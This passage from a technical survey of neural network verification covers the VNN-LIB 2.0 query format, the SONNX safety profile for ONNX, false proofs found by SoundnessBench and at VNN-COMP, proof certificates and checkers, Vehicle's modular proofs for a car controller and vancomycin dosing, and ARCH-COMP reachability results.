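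The keyword `equal-to` requires the same model file, not just two files that compute the same function. A solver can therefore reuse any bound that depends only on the shared input range. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much faster, though they give no measurements.

A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues also suggest it for comparing a network with its quantised version. The typing rules complicate this comparison if the quantised network returns integers, because a query cannot subtract an integer from a float. The query's author would have to add a conversion to the model or declare all the values as real numbers.

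### Permission to reason about real numbers

Most verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, so strictly speaking they do not answer queries about float32. To avoid excluding these verifiers, Roy and colleagues added a type called `real`, which the person writing a query must use throughout or not at all. By using it, the writer explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network when it runs.

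The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose a network computes (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, and the query asks whether some input between 0 and 1.5 gives an output above 1.5. Over the real numbers, the output equals the input, so the answer is "unsat". In single precision, an input of 1.5 gives 2, so the answer is "sat". Each answer is correct if the query declares the matching type. In version 1.0, a solver using real arithmetic and one using single precision would have received the same file, and nobody could have said which answer was wrong.

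There is a good practical case for the `real` type. Without it, most leading tools would have violated the standard, and their developers would probably have ignored the standard and kept using real numbers without saying so. With `real`, the assumption is visible in the query, and developers of floating-point verifiers get a clear target. Sometimes the query's author also wants real numbers, for instance when the result is used in a proof about a car whose position is a real number.

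However, the person who relies on the result may not have written the query. A tool such as Vehicle or a competition organiser may select `real` for an engineer who never reads the file. If few verifiers can answer float32 queries about large networks, almost everyone will select `real`, and readers will learn little from the label.

The real-valued function that the definition requires for each model also need not be close to the floating-point one, and the query has no place for a limit on the difference. An author can therefore accept the risk of a difference but cannot specify how large a difference is acceptable. On balance, the type is still better than saying nothing, and a later version could attach an error bound to it, similar to the one that Murray computes for small networks.

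### Uptake at VNN-COMP 2026

Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these files and fell back to the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they did not support.

This is fast adoption for a standard published the same year, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The regular-track benchmarks also had 1.0 versions, so they could not depend on anything that only 2.0 can express, and the track mainly tested whether tools could read the new notation. Some extended-track benchmarks existed only in 2.0 and could therefore use the new features.

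The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 next year and to adopt its standard command-line interface. The interface lets a verifier report which features it supports, so a developer can accept the new format without first adding support for several networks or hidden layers.

### What the definition can do before ONNX has a semantics

Roy and colleagues say that VNN-LIB can have a rigorous semantics even though ONNX has no formal semantics. This is true of the language as a whole, but the meaning of any particular query contains ⟦m⟧. Until somebody defines that function for ONNX files, the definition gives the query a meaning only on the assumption that the model has one.

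Some theorems hold for any network theory. For example, asserting "a and b" is equivalent to asserting a and b separately. A query that asserts "a or b" can be split into two smaller queries, one asserting a and the other b, and it is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. A developer can prove such theorems once in Agda and use them with every version of ONNX.

Other steps look just as obvious but depend on extra assumptions about numbers. Branch and bound splits a query at x = 0 because every number is either at most 0 or at least 0. A network theory does not guarantee this, since the format supplies the comparison, and the floating-point value NaN is neither at most 0 nor at least 0. So a proof that a solver is correct would need those assumptions as well as a definition of every operator in the network.

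The definition also requires ⟦m⟧ to provide one function for each model output, but the same ONNX file can give slightly different results on different hardware. Anyone specifying ⟦m⟧ has to either choose one order of floating-point operations, which many devices will not follow, or change the definition to allow a set of possible outputs. VNN-COMP in effect makes such a choice for counterexamples by fixing one version of ONNX Runtime.

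George and colleagues avoid the slot because TorchLean defines its own graphs in Lean, but a network stored as an ONNX file has to go through an unverified import.

### The ONNX safety profile

The most direct attempt to give a model file a fixed meaning comes from engineers who have to certify aircraft software. They need a file clear enough that one team can train the network and another can implement it. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details, and leaves fixing them to a working group within the ONNX community. The group formed in 2024 to write SONNX, a safety-related profile that would precisely define a subset of ONNX.

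The profile is still unfinished. In May 2026 Roy and colleagues wrote that the group had announced no release date. In *SONNX*, a conference talk the same year, Jenn promised "initial results". IRT Saint Exupéry, which leads the group with Airbus, advertised an internship from March to August 2026 to specify more operators and prove code for them (*Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées*, 2025).

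Some parts already exist. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two papers from the group for conferences in 2026, one about operators and one about graphs. The code for the operator paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers a small set of operators, including addition and the sigmoid function. Each operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, followed by two formal specifications in Why3, the platform on which CAISAR is built.

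For addition, the upper specification can define each element of the result as the sum of the two elements in the same position. The lower one must account for memory, which stores an array as a single row of numbers. In an array with three columns, counting from 0, the element in row 1 and column 2 is at position 1 × 3 + 2 = 5. A proof shows that the lower specification gives the results the upper one requires, and Why3 then generates C code from the lower one. The graph paper takes the same approach to running a whole network. It starts from a semantics that leaves some choices open and proves that a concrete implementation is deterministic and correct.

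A complete semantics for ONNX may not be necessary. The two-neuron network needs only multiplication, addition and ReLU, and a few dozen operators would probably cover most benchmark networks. Somebody would still have to connect the Why3 definitions to the Agda version of VNN-LIB.

The profile has drawn some criticism within aviation. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the approach promising but says its usefulness depends on qualified tools that can read SONNX files and generate code from them. It also objects that the format is proprietary and that few people in machine learning use it. Calling the format proprietary seems unfair, because the group works in the open and, according to Jenn, intends to stay within the ONNX standard.

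The paper's other objection, about speed, is harder to answer. If the profile prescribes the algorithm for each operator, programmers cannot rearrange the calculation to suit a particular processor. Critical Software suggests using the verified code as a reference for testing faster versions. That would keep the speed, but tests cover only the inputs tried. The helicopter project instead passes the network between teams in ordinary ONNX, designs the algorithm again in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and copies the weights across with a Python script.

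## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier can give a wrong answer even when the query has an exact meaning, because verifiers are large programs with bugs. If it returns a counterexample, running the network on that input is enough to check it, but running the network is not enough to check a claim that no counterexample exists.

Developers have mostly checked a verifier's claim that a property holds by comparing its answer with those of other verifiers. This exposes a wrong claim only if another tool finds a counterexample, and on hard queries there may not be one, or nobody may be able to find it. At VNN-COMP 2023, for instance, no entrant found a counterexample on the vision transformer benchmark, and Marabou reported a proof for every query. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

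### Networks with hidden counterexamples

A verifier can be tested on networks for which the correct answer is known in advance. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks that assign lists of 10 to 75 random numbers to one of two classes. For ten inputs per network, they chose a nearby point, close to the edge of the allowed region, and trained the network to misclassify it. They planted no counterexample for ten more inputs, so that a developer could not assume every property was false.

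The counterexamples also had to be hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack that follows the network's gradients in search of a wrong answer. If this attack found the counterexample, the test would end before the verifier tried to prove anything. The team therefore trained the networks to resist attacks everywhere else in the region, which conflicts with training them to fail at the planted point.

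Two techniques made this possible. The loss for a planted point was roughly

max(0, score of right class − score of wrong class + 0.01).

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it does not reward a wider lead, which would make the point conspicuous. The team also trained each network against the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training. In a comparison on four kinds of network, using only the newest attack left no counterexamples hidden, while using the last 300 left an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 hidden.

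Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks much harder, with up to 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and kept the 206 counterexamples that no attack had found. In the two networks they examined more closely, on average, changing each input by less than 0.001 was enough to restore the right answer.

Any proof of one of these 206 queries is false. The table shows how many false proofs each verifier produced with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The results for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are from splitting on neurons. When splitting on inputs, they produced seven and four false proofs, respectively.

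| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activations, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | (does not accept vision transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | (does not accept vision transformers) |

An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. The pooling errors came from a single wrong assumption in the bounding code, that the step between positions always equals the width of the window. With a window of two and a step of one, the second output is the average of the second and third numbers, but under that assumption it would be the average of the third and fourth. The code gave no warning when the assumption was false.

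This code belonged to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, so the two verifiers agreed on the same false proofs. Agreement between tools is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The developers have since fixed the library. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how Marabou worked with the optimiser Gurobi but have not found the exact cause.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the benchmark by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the computed bounds too narrow, and the other made the verifier discard a random share of its new cases. On four networks, the first false proofs appeared only when the bounds were at least 26% too narrow or the verifier was discarding at least 38% of new cases. The paper presents this as a success, but it also means that a verifier could discard a third of its new cases and still pass on these networks.

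### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, takes away 150 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool returns a valid counterexample.

A false proof can therefore earn points. If another tool exposes it with probability c, it is worth on average

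10(1 − c) − 150c = 10 − 160c

points. This is positive whenever c is below 1/16, so the penalty is a strong deterrent on easy queries and a weak one on queries where counterexamples are hard to find.

In 2025 the organisers published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when they ran it. In the other, it could fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶, because they had found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track, from the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues.

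| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| vibecheck, Bright and n2v | – | – | 0 |

These counts mix false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or that failed when the organisers ran them. Agate's developer, for example, blames a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. That kind of mistake is harmless to a careful user, who would notice it at once.

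In the 2025 competition, whether an answer counted as wrong could depend on the checking rule. The competition included a 50-query version of SoundnessBench, a benchmark meant to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for all 50, while NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Under the exact rule, all three tools received full credit for these answers, although the answers contradicted one another. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's total of wrong answers rises by exactly 12 and CORA's by exactly 18, so the added wrong answers are almost certainly these claimed proofs.

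On the text benchmark safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and returned counterexamples for the other 647, but SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs under the exact rule. At least 362 of those proofs contradict α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule with 190 proofs and 1,900 points. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its total fell to −1,140. NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

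In 2026, SoundnessBench had 60 queries about two networks. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one wrongly, for 440 points, and lost to vibecheck, which answered 53 correctly and none wrongly. NeuralSAT gave 27 correct answers and eight wrong ones. It lost more points on safeNLP, where it answered 963 of the 1,080 queries correctly but 86 wrong answers brought its total down to −3,270. The organisers count a negative total as zero, so once a total reaches zero, further wrong answers don't lower the score. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in place of its wrong answers on these two benchmarks, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

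A verifier loses no points for an error that nobody can demonstrate. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026, although its developer calls its proofs unsound. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer queries, and no other tool's results contradicted it. That claim cut α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark from 100 to 61.5. ACT may be right, but Marabou's false proofs on the same benchmark went unchallenged in 2023.

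Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers of both kinds. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, encoded 100 logical formulas as small networks; 50 of the formulas have solutions and 50 do not. The organisers say they will look into using such known answers for scoring. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to supply a proof with every "unsat" answer.

### A certificate for the two-neuron network

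A proof of this kind is called a certificate. For linear inequalities, the standard certificate comes from a lemma that Gyula Farkas published in 1902. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, you can always multiply each one by some non-negative number and add the results to get something plainly false, such as 0.5 ≤ 0.

For the two-neuron network from earlier, the property is y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Branch and bound splits the query at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, the network's output is y = x, and a counterexample would have to satisfy all three of these inequalities:

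| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y − x ≤ 0 | the network, since y = x | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | the input range | 1 |
| 1.5 − y ≤ 0 | the failure of the property, y ≥ 1.5 | 1 |

Adding them cancels x and y and leaves 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false, so no such input exists in this case. When x ≤ 0, the output is y = −x, and adding y + x ≤ 0, −x ≤ 1 and 1.5 − y ≤ 0 gives the same contradiction. The certificate for the whole query consists of the split and the two lists of multipliers.

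The multipliers are not always 1. If the output were 2x, proving y ≤ 2.5 would require multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 so that the x terms cancel.

A checker has to confirm that each inequality comes from the query or the network, that no multiplier is negative, that the sum is false, and that the two cases cover every input. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a faulty verifier reported y ≤ 0.9 and supplied the same multipliers, the sum would be 0.9 ≤ 1, which is true, so the checker would reject the certificate.

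### Marabou's proofs and a verified checker

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou uses the simplex method, which repeatedly combines the network's equations. When Marabou reaches a contradiction, it can recover the multipliers from the combinations it has already made.

The verifier's proofs are trees in which each branching point splits on one ReLU and each leaf has multipliers that rule out its case. The trees also contain small lemmas for steps that Farkas's lemma does not cover. In the two-neuron network, one branch of the split on h₁ gives x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, but the proof also needs h₂ = 0. The multipliers show that the input to h₂, −x, is at most 0, and a fixed rule about ReLU then gives h₂ = 0. The checker verifies both steps.

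Rounding is also a problem here, because multipliers in floating-point arithmetic may not cancel every term exactly. Marabou can tolerate this because it keeps limits on all its variables. In the case x ≥ 0, the network requires x − y = 0, but x is at most 1 and y is at least 1.5, so x − y is at most −0.5. If rounding left a stray 0.001h₁ in the sum, that term could add at most 0.001, so the result would still be negative. Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and reported that it produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time.

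The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users still had to trust its code and its rounding. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote another checker in the proof assistant Imandra, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They proved that if this checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower than the C++ version because exact fractions tend to grow longer with each operation, while floats have a fixed length.

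Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to one verifier, so it cannot test others. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), two of whom develop NeuralSAT, address this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Their format records a tree of cases, split by whether neurons are active or inactive, which any verifier that splits on ReLUs can supply. The checker must itself prove that each case is impossible. It therefore does more work than a checker that only adds up inequalities, and it has more code to trust.

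Some verifiers first replace a network with a simpler one. For these, Elboher, Isac and colleagues ask for two proofs in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), one about the simpler network and another that the replacement was legitimate.

Proof size is the main difficulty for large networks. Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits on ACAS Xu's Property 3, and a proof tree with that many splits has 1,241 leaves. A verifier running on a graphics processor may examine far more cases on a far larger network. Storing one 4-byte number per neuron for 100,000 cases of a network with 10,000 neurons would take 4 gigabytes. A slow checker could also take longer to check the whole proof than the verifier took to produce it.

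### Proving the bounding rules once

Instead of checking every answer, developers can prove that the rules behind the answers are correct. One such rule is the upper line for a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

When z is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. When z is positive, the right side exceeds the left by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is also at least 0. The argument works for every l, u and z, so it covers every such neuron in every network.

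Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) automate such arguments in *ConstraintFlow*, a small language for writing bounding rules. A method that takes thousands of lines in an ordinary library takes a few dozen in ConstraintFlow. An SMT solver then searches for a case where a rule fails. If a programmer forgot to subtract l and wrote uz/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where ReLU gives 1 but the faulty rule gives an upper bound of 0.5. The original version checked rules for networks up to a fixed size. A follow-up, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), covers networks of any size by reasoning about a symbolic network.

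This adds almost no computation per query, and it suits researchers who invent new bounding methods and would otherwise have to write the proofs by hand. But it only shows that the rule is right, not that the verifier applies it correctly. In the pooling bug, for example, auto_LiRPA averaged the wrong numbers. A proof of the averaging rule would not have revealed that unless the verifier's code had been generated from the rule and its description of the layer. The solver also treats the numbers as real numbers, so the proof does not cover rounding inside the verifier. TorchLean's interval proofs go further, because they concern the same graph that TorchLean evaluates.

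### Comparing bounds with actual runs

ACT uses a test that takes less computation, running the network on sample inputs and comparing its internal values with the bounds the verifier computed. Suppose a bug led a verifier to conclude that h₂ in the two-neuron network lies between 0 and 0.5. A single run at x = −0.8 would expose the error, because h₂ is 0.8 there.

The test detects a bug from a wrong bound in any layer, even if the final answer is right, whereas SoundnessBench detects a bug only when it leads to a false proof. The test also works on ordinary networks, and developers can use the failing layer to locate the bug.

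Random testing can miss a verifier's mistakes because random inputs rarely produce extreme values. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1. The sum can be anything from −100 to 100, but for random inputs its standard deviation is only about 5.8. If a faulty verifier gave the limits as −50 and 50, a random input would reveal the mistake only if the sum were more than eight standard deviations from the average. An attack that pushed the sum upwards would find the mistake immediately. Deeper in a network, however, attacks can fail too, as SoundnessBench shows.

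ACT itself gave ten wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026, so the test had not removed every fault from its own code or output.

### What each remedy leaves to trust

| Remedy | What users still have to trust | Cost | Would it have caught the pooling bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | the checker, and its reading of the network and the query | storage and checking time for every proof | yes, if the checker read the layer correctly |
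| Verified bounding rules | the SMT solver or proof assistant, and that the code follows the rules | one proof per rule | no, unless the code came from the rules |
| Sampled runs | that the samples included a revealing input | a few extra runs of the network | probably, since real runs use the right window |

Certificates give the strongest guarantee about a particular answer but require the most work. They make sense for a small network in an aircraft, where one proof may matter for years, and less sense for a researcher who runs thousands of robustness queries a day. A developer could also combine the remedies, using sampled runs to find bugs early, proving new bounding rules before relying on them, and producing certificates only for the final results.

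### A verifier written by an AI system

Trust is a more pressing question when nobody wrote the verifier by hand. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes from a person's description, often without the person reading the code closely. The verifier combines most of the known methods, including zonotopes, tuned slopes and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

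The verifier came second at VNN-COMP 2026 and made no recorded mistakes. The same university's older verifier, nnenum, had 58, so human authorship doesn't guarantee correctness either.

The organisers could test vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running them. Its 1,947 proofs are harder to check. Of these, 1,286 were on the 13 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN solved every query, so α,β-CROWN would have found a counterexample if any of them were false. The other 661 were on benchmarks where α,β-CROWN left some queries unsolved, so some of those proofs may not have been checked this way. Overall, the results are good evidence that vibecheck is usually right on networks like the ones in the competition.

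It is much weaker evidence about other networks. Bugs usually depend on a particular feature and can stay hidden until a network has it. SoundnessBench exposed the pooling bug in the version of α,β-CROWN entered in VNN-COMP 2024. The two tools may also share mistakes, because vibecheck uses bounding methods like α,β-CROWN's, and an AI system may have learned those methods from the same public code. If vibecheck's makers used past benchmarks to find and fix errors, as most developers would, a clean record on similar benchmarks is less surprising.

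With certificates, most of these doubts would no longer matter. A user could accept vibecheck's proofs without reading its code or knowing who wrote it, as long as a trusted checker accepted them. People would then have to review only the checker, or prove it correct as Desmartin and colleagues did. An AI system could write the code that produces the certificates, because the checker would reject any invalid proof caused by a mistake in that code.

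## Whether a proof about a network carries over to the system around it

Proofs about ordinary programs can build on one another. Once someone has proved that a function returns the largest number in a list, anyone can use that fact in a proof about a program that calls the function, without looking at the loop inside it. The second proof only has to show that the program never passes the function an empty list. If a programmer later replaces the loop with a faster one that meets the same specification, the proof about the calling program still holds.

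A proof about a network can support a proof about the whole program if the proved property covers every input that the program might pass to the network. Local robustness seldom does. A proof that a classifier is stable around 200 test images is of little use in a proof about a car's brakes, because the next camera frame will almost certainly not be close to any of the 200. The embedding gap also separates the two proofs, since the proof about the program deals with quantities such as metres or money and the proof about the network deals with vectors.

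### Three lemmas

For example, an insurer's program might use a network to decide whether to pay a claim automatically or refer it to a person. Call the surrounding program s and the network f. A function e first turns the claim into a vector, for instance by dividing an amount of up to £10,000 by 10,000. After the network runs, a function u turns its score into a decision, with any score above 0.5 meaning "refer". The complete program is s(u∘f∘e), where u∘f∘e means applying e, then f, then u.

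In *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof about such a program into three lemmas. Ψ is the property of the whole program, Φ is the property of the decision step u∘f∘e, and Ξ is the property of the network alone.

| Lemma | Statement | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)) | if the decision step refers every claim over £8,000, the program never pays one automatically |
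| 2 | for every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e) | if the network scores above 0.5 whenever the scaled amount is above 0.8, the decision step refers every claim over £8,000 |
| 3 | Ξ(f) | this particular network does score above 0.5 there |

Lemmas 1 and 2 hold for any function with the required property, so an insurer who retrains the network has to prove only Lemma 3 again.

A person can prove Lemma 1 in a proof assistant, and a verifier can prove Lemma 3. Lemma 2 suits neither tool, because verifiers are not designed for yes-or-no values or for whatever code e and u contain, and in a proof assistant somebody would have to write out Ξ by hand and reason about it, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. According to Daggitt and colleagues, people usually write the property three times, once each for training, the verifier and the proof assistant.

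### A yes-or-no input

If the claim form also asks whether there is a police report, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the exact network property has two cases for the verifier to check. With 20 such questions, it would have 2²⁰ cases, or about a million.

The usual shortcut is to let x₁ take any value from 0 to 1. A successful proof is still valid, because that range includes both real answers, but a failed proof can be inconclusive. The network might give a large claim a score of 0.6 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 but only 0.4 at x₁ = 0.5. The verifier would then return a counterexample with x₁ = 0.5, which is not a possible answer to the police-report question, and the insurer would still not know whether the property holds for real claims.

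Vehicle's compiler can split an "or" into separate queries and combine the answers, which makes the exact version easier to write but doesn't reduce the computation needed to verify it. Designers can also keep discrete inputs out of the network. In ACAS Xu, ordinary code uses the previous advisory to choose which network to run, so no network receives a meaningless value such as "advisory 2.5". This works only when these inputs have few possible combinations of values.

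### A function known only by its property

With Vehicle, the user writes Φ, e and u once, and the compiler produces a file for the proof assistant as well as the queries and the loss function. In slightly simplified form, the file for Agda looks like this:

```
postulate steer : Input → Output

safe : ∀ x → InRange x → Steady x
safe = checkVehicleProperty record
  { proofCache = "car.vclp" }
```

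The first line declares the network and its type but does not define it. The rest states the property the verifier proved. Other Agda proofs can use `safe` like any theorem, although Agda has not checked the verifier's work.

Agda users may recheck a file several times a minute, so rerunning the verifier each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead stores the verifier's result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. When Agda reaches `safe`, Vehicle compares the stored hash with that of the current file. If somebody has retrained the network since verification, the hashes differ and the proof fails.

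If the verifier gave a wrong answer, the theorem would describe a different function from the one in the car. That alone would not make Agda's logic inconsistent, because Agda contains no other information about `steer` that could contradict the property. Assuming a property that no function could satisfy is more dangerous, because it would make every statement provable.

The compiler could also make a mistake. People write Vehicle specifications as true-or-false expressions, but Agda distinguishes between expressions it can compute and propositions that need a proof. It can compute "not (x ≤ 0)" for a given rational number, but not "not (for every x, …)" when the statement involves the network. If a specification uses the same definition in both ways, the compiler has to produce two versions of it.

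Daggitt and colleagues describe this step in their 2026 paper and argue that it preserves meaning. Their argument assumes that the type checker and two other parts of the compiler work correctly, and nobody has checked the argument in a proof assistant. As printed, one of their definitions translates "implies" as "or", which would make "false implies false" false. This may be a slip in the paper and not in the compiler, but a similar mistake in the compiler could change the theorem without causing an error.

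### Why the car stays on the road

In the main example, a car drives in a cross-wind along a straight road 6 metres wide while a network adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

The proof is by induction, and the arithmetic is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's last two distances from the centre of the road, and p₂ the next. In each step the car moves by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. Its next move therefore differs from its last one only by the network's correction c and the shift in the wind d:

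p₂ − p₁ = (p₁ − p₀) + c + d.

The network does not receive p₁ and p₀ themselves. It receives the readings p₁ + e₁ and p₀ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are the sensor errors. The verified property, described earlier, requires c to be within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. So for some r between −1.25 and 1.25,

c = (p₀ + e₀) − 2(p₁ + e₁) + r.

Substituting this into the first equation cancels both positions and leaves

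p₂ = e₀ − 2e₁ + r + d.

The right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 in absolute value, so the car is still on the road. The verified property applies only to readings of up to 3.25, but a car within 3 metres of the centre with a sensor error of at most 0.25 always gives such a reading. The same argument therefore works at every later step.

Daggitt and colleagues believed this was the first complete modular proof to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant. However, the proof has no margin for a larger sensor error. An error of 0.3 would raise the sum to 3.15, and the proof would fail. The model also treats the car as a point, so part of a real car could be off the road while the theorem still held.

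The example does not show why anyone would need a network. The formula "previous reading minus twice the current one" satisfies the property exactly, so one line of ordinary code could steer the car. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and think the real challenge is to design systems whose safety-critical behaviour can be proved while the network can still serve other goals, such as reaching a destination.

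### The same proof in four proof assistants

To prove the car theorem in each of four proof assistants, Daggitt and colleagues had to write a library of missing definitions, mainly for tensors, and a new part of Vehicle's compiler.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New library code (lines) | 396 | 1,158 | 178 | 1,739 |
| New compiler code (lines) | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
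| Numbers | rationals | reals | reals | reals |
| Detects a changed network file | yes | yes | no | no |

Isabelle needed little library code because it already had a tensor library. By comparison, Vehicle's links to training and verification tools take up about 64,000 lines, so supporting another proof assistant takes relatively little code once those links exist.

The differences between the provers affect what each proof covers. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses rationals there, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. In Isabelle and Imandra, an engineer could retrain the network, forget to verify it again, and see no error. One advantage of Isabelle is that it makes the network's property an explicit assumption of each theorem that uses it, whereas Rocq and Imandra take the property as an axiom. If Isabelle could later import a proof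 from the verifier, that proof could replace the assumption.

The paper also argues against defining the network itself in a proof assistant, as TorchLean does. It notes that PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three, and that no proof assistant its authors knew of could connect to modern training libraries. TorchLean weakens both points, since it supports many more operations and can train networks. But keeping the network outside the proof assistant lets several proof assistants share the same tools.

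### Doses that never add up to too much

The second theorem in the 2026 paper is about the network that chooses doses of vancomycin. The car moves in separate time steps, but the amount of drug in a patient's blood changes continuously. The amount rises to a peak as the body absorbs a dose, then falls as the body eliminates it. The model adds up the amounts from all the doses so far, and according to the theorem, the total never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives.

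The network property requires the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay within the limit. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose alone must peak at no more than 8. The contribution from earlier doses is already falling, so it stays at or below 12, and the total cannot pass 20. The same reasoning applies to the next dose.

This works only if earlier doses have passed their peaks, so the proof assumes a minimum time between doses. A single dose peaks after

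ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

units of time, where kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination. With the rates in the paper's example command, 3.5 and 4.5, the peak comes after about 0.25 units.

Marabou verified the network property for a small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The rest of the proof took about 1,200 lines of Rocq and used around 200 items from existing libraries. The team also had to prove new facts about derivatives, which are now part of Rocq's mathematical library. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first such result for a continuous system in a general-purpose proof assistant. The proof would be hard to repeat in Agda or Imandra, whose libraries lack the necessary calculus.

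The Rocq proof also checks that the constants standing in for exponentials in the Vehicle specification are valid upper and lower bounds, so a wrong constant should make the proof fail. The text of *Vancomycert* reverses two cases, but the specification printed in the 2026 paper has them the right way round.

The theorem is narrow as a medical guarantee. Marabou checked only patients with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and weights of up to 100 kg, so the proof doesn't cover someone at 36.4 °C. The rates kₐ and kₑ differ between patients, and each new pair of values needs another run of Marabou. The model treats the body as a single volume of blood. It also gives the network the exact concentration, whereas the car's proof allowed for sensor error. The theorem concerns only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it.

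### Computing the whole loop instead

Reachability tools avoid the three lemmas by analysing the network and its surroundings together. They start with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within certain ranges, and compute a set that contains every output the network could give for those states. They then use the equations of motion to find every state that could follow, and repeat the process from there. If none of these sets of states includes an unsafe one, the system is safe for the period covered.

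The sets of possible states that a tool computes tend to grow too large. Consider a system with one number x, in which the network returns −x and each step adds half of that to x, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, a tool that used plain intervals would add a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and get a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range would extend to about 58 in each direction, although the true value would be within 0.001 of zero. Real tools track how the output depends on x, which eliminates the error in this example, but curved functions still introduce some error at every step.

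ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. The category's eighth edition had four tools and 12 benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). CORA proved 14 of its 23 instances safe or successful, found violations in seven and could not decide two. The table shows some of its results.

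| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Simple aeroplane | 2 s | violation found | 7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
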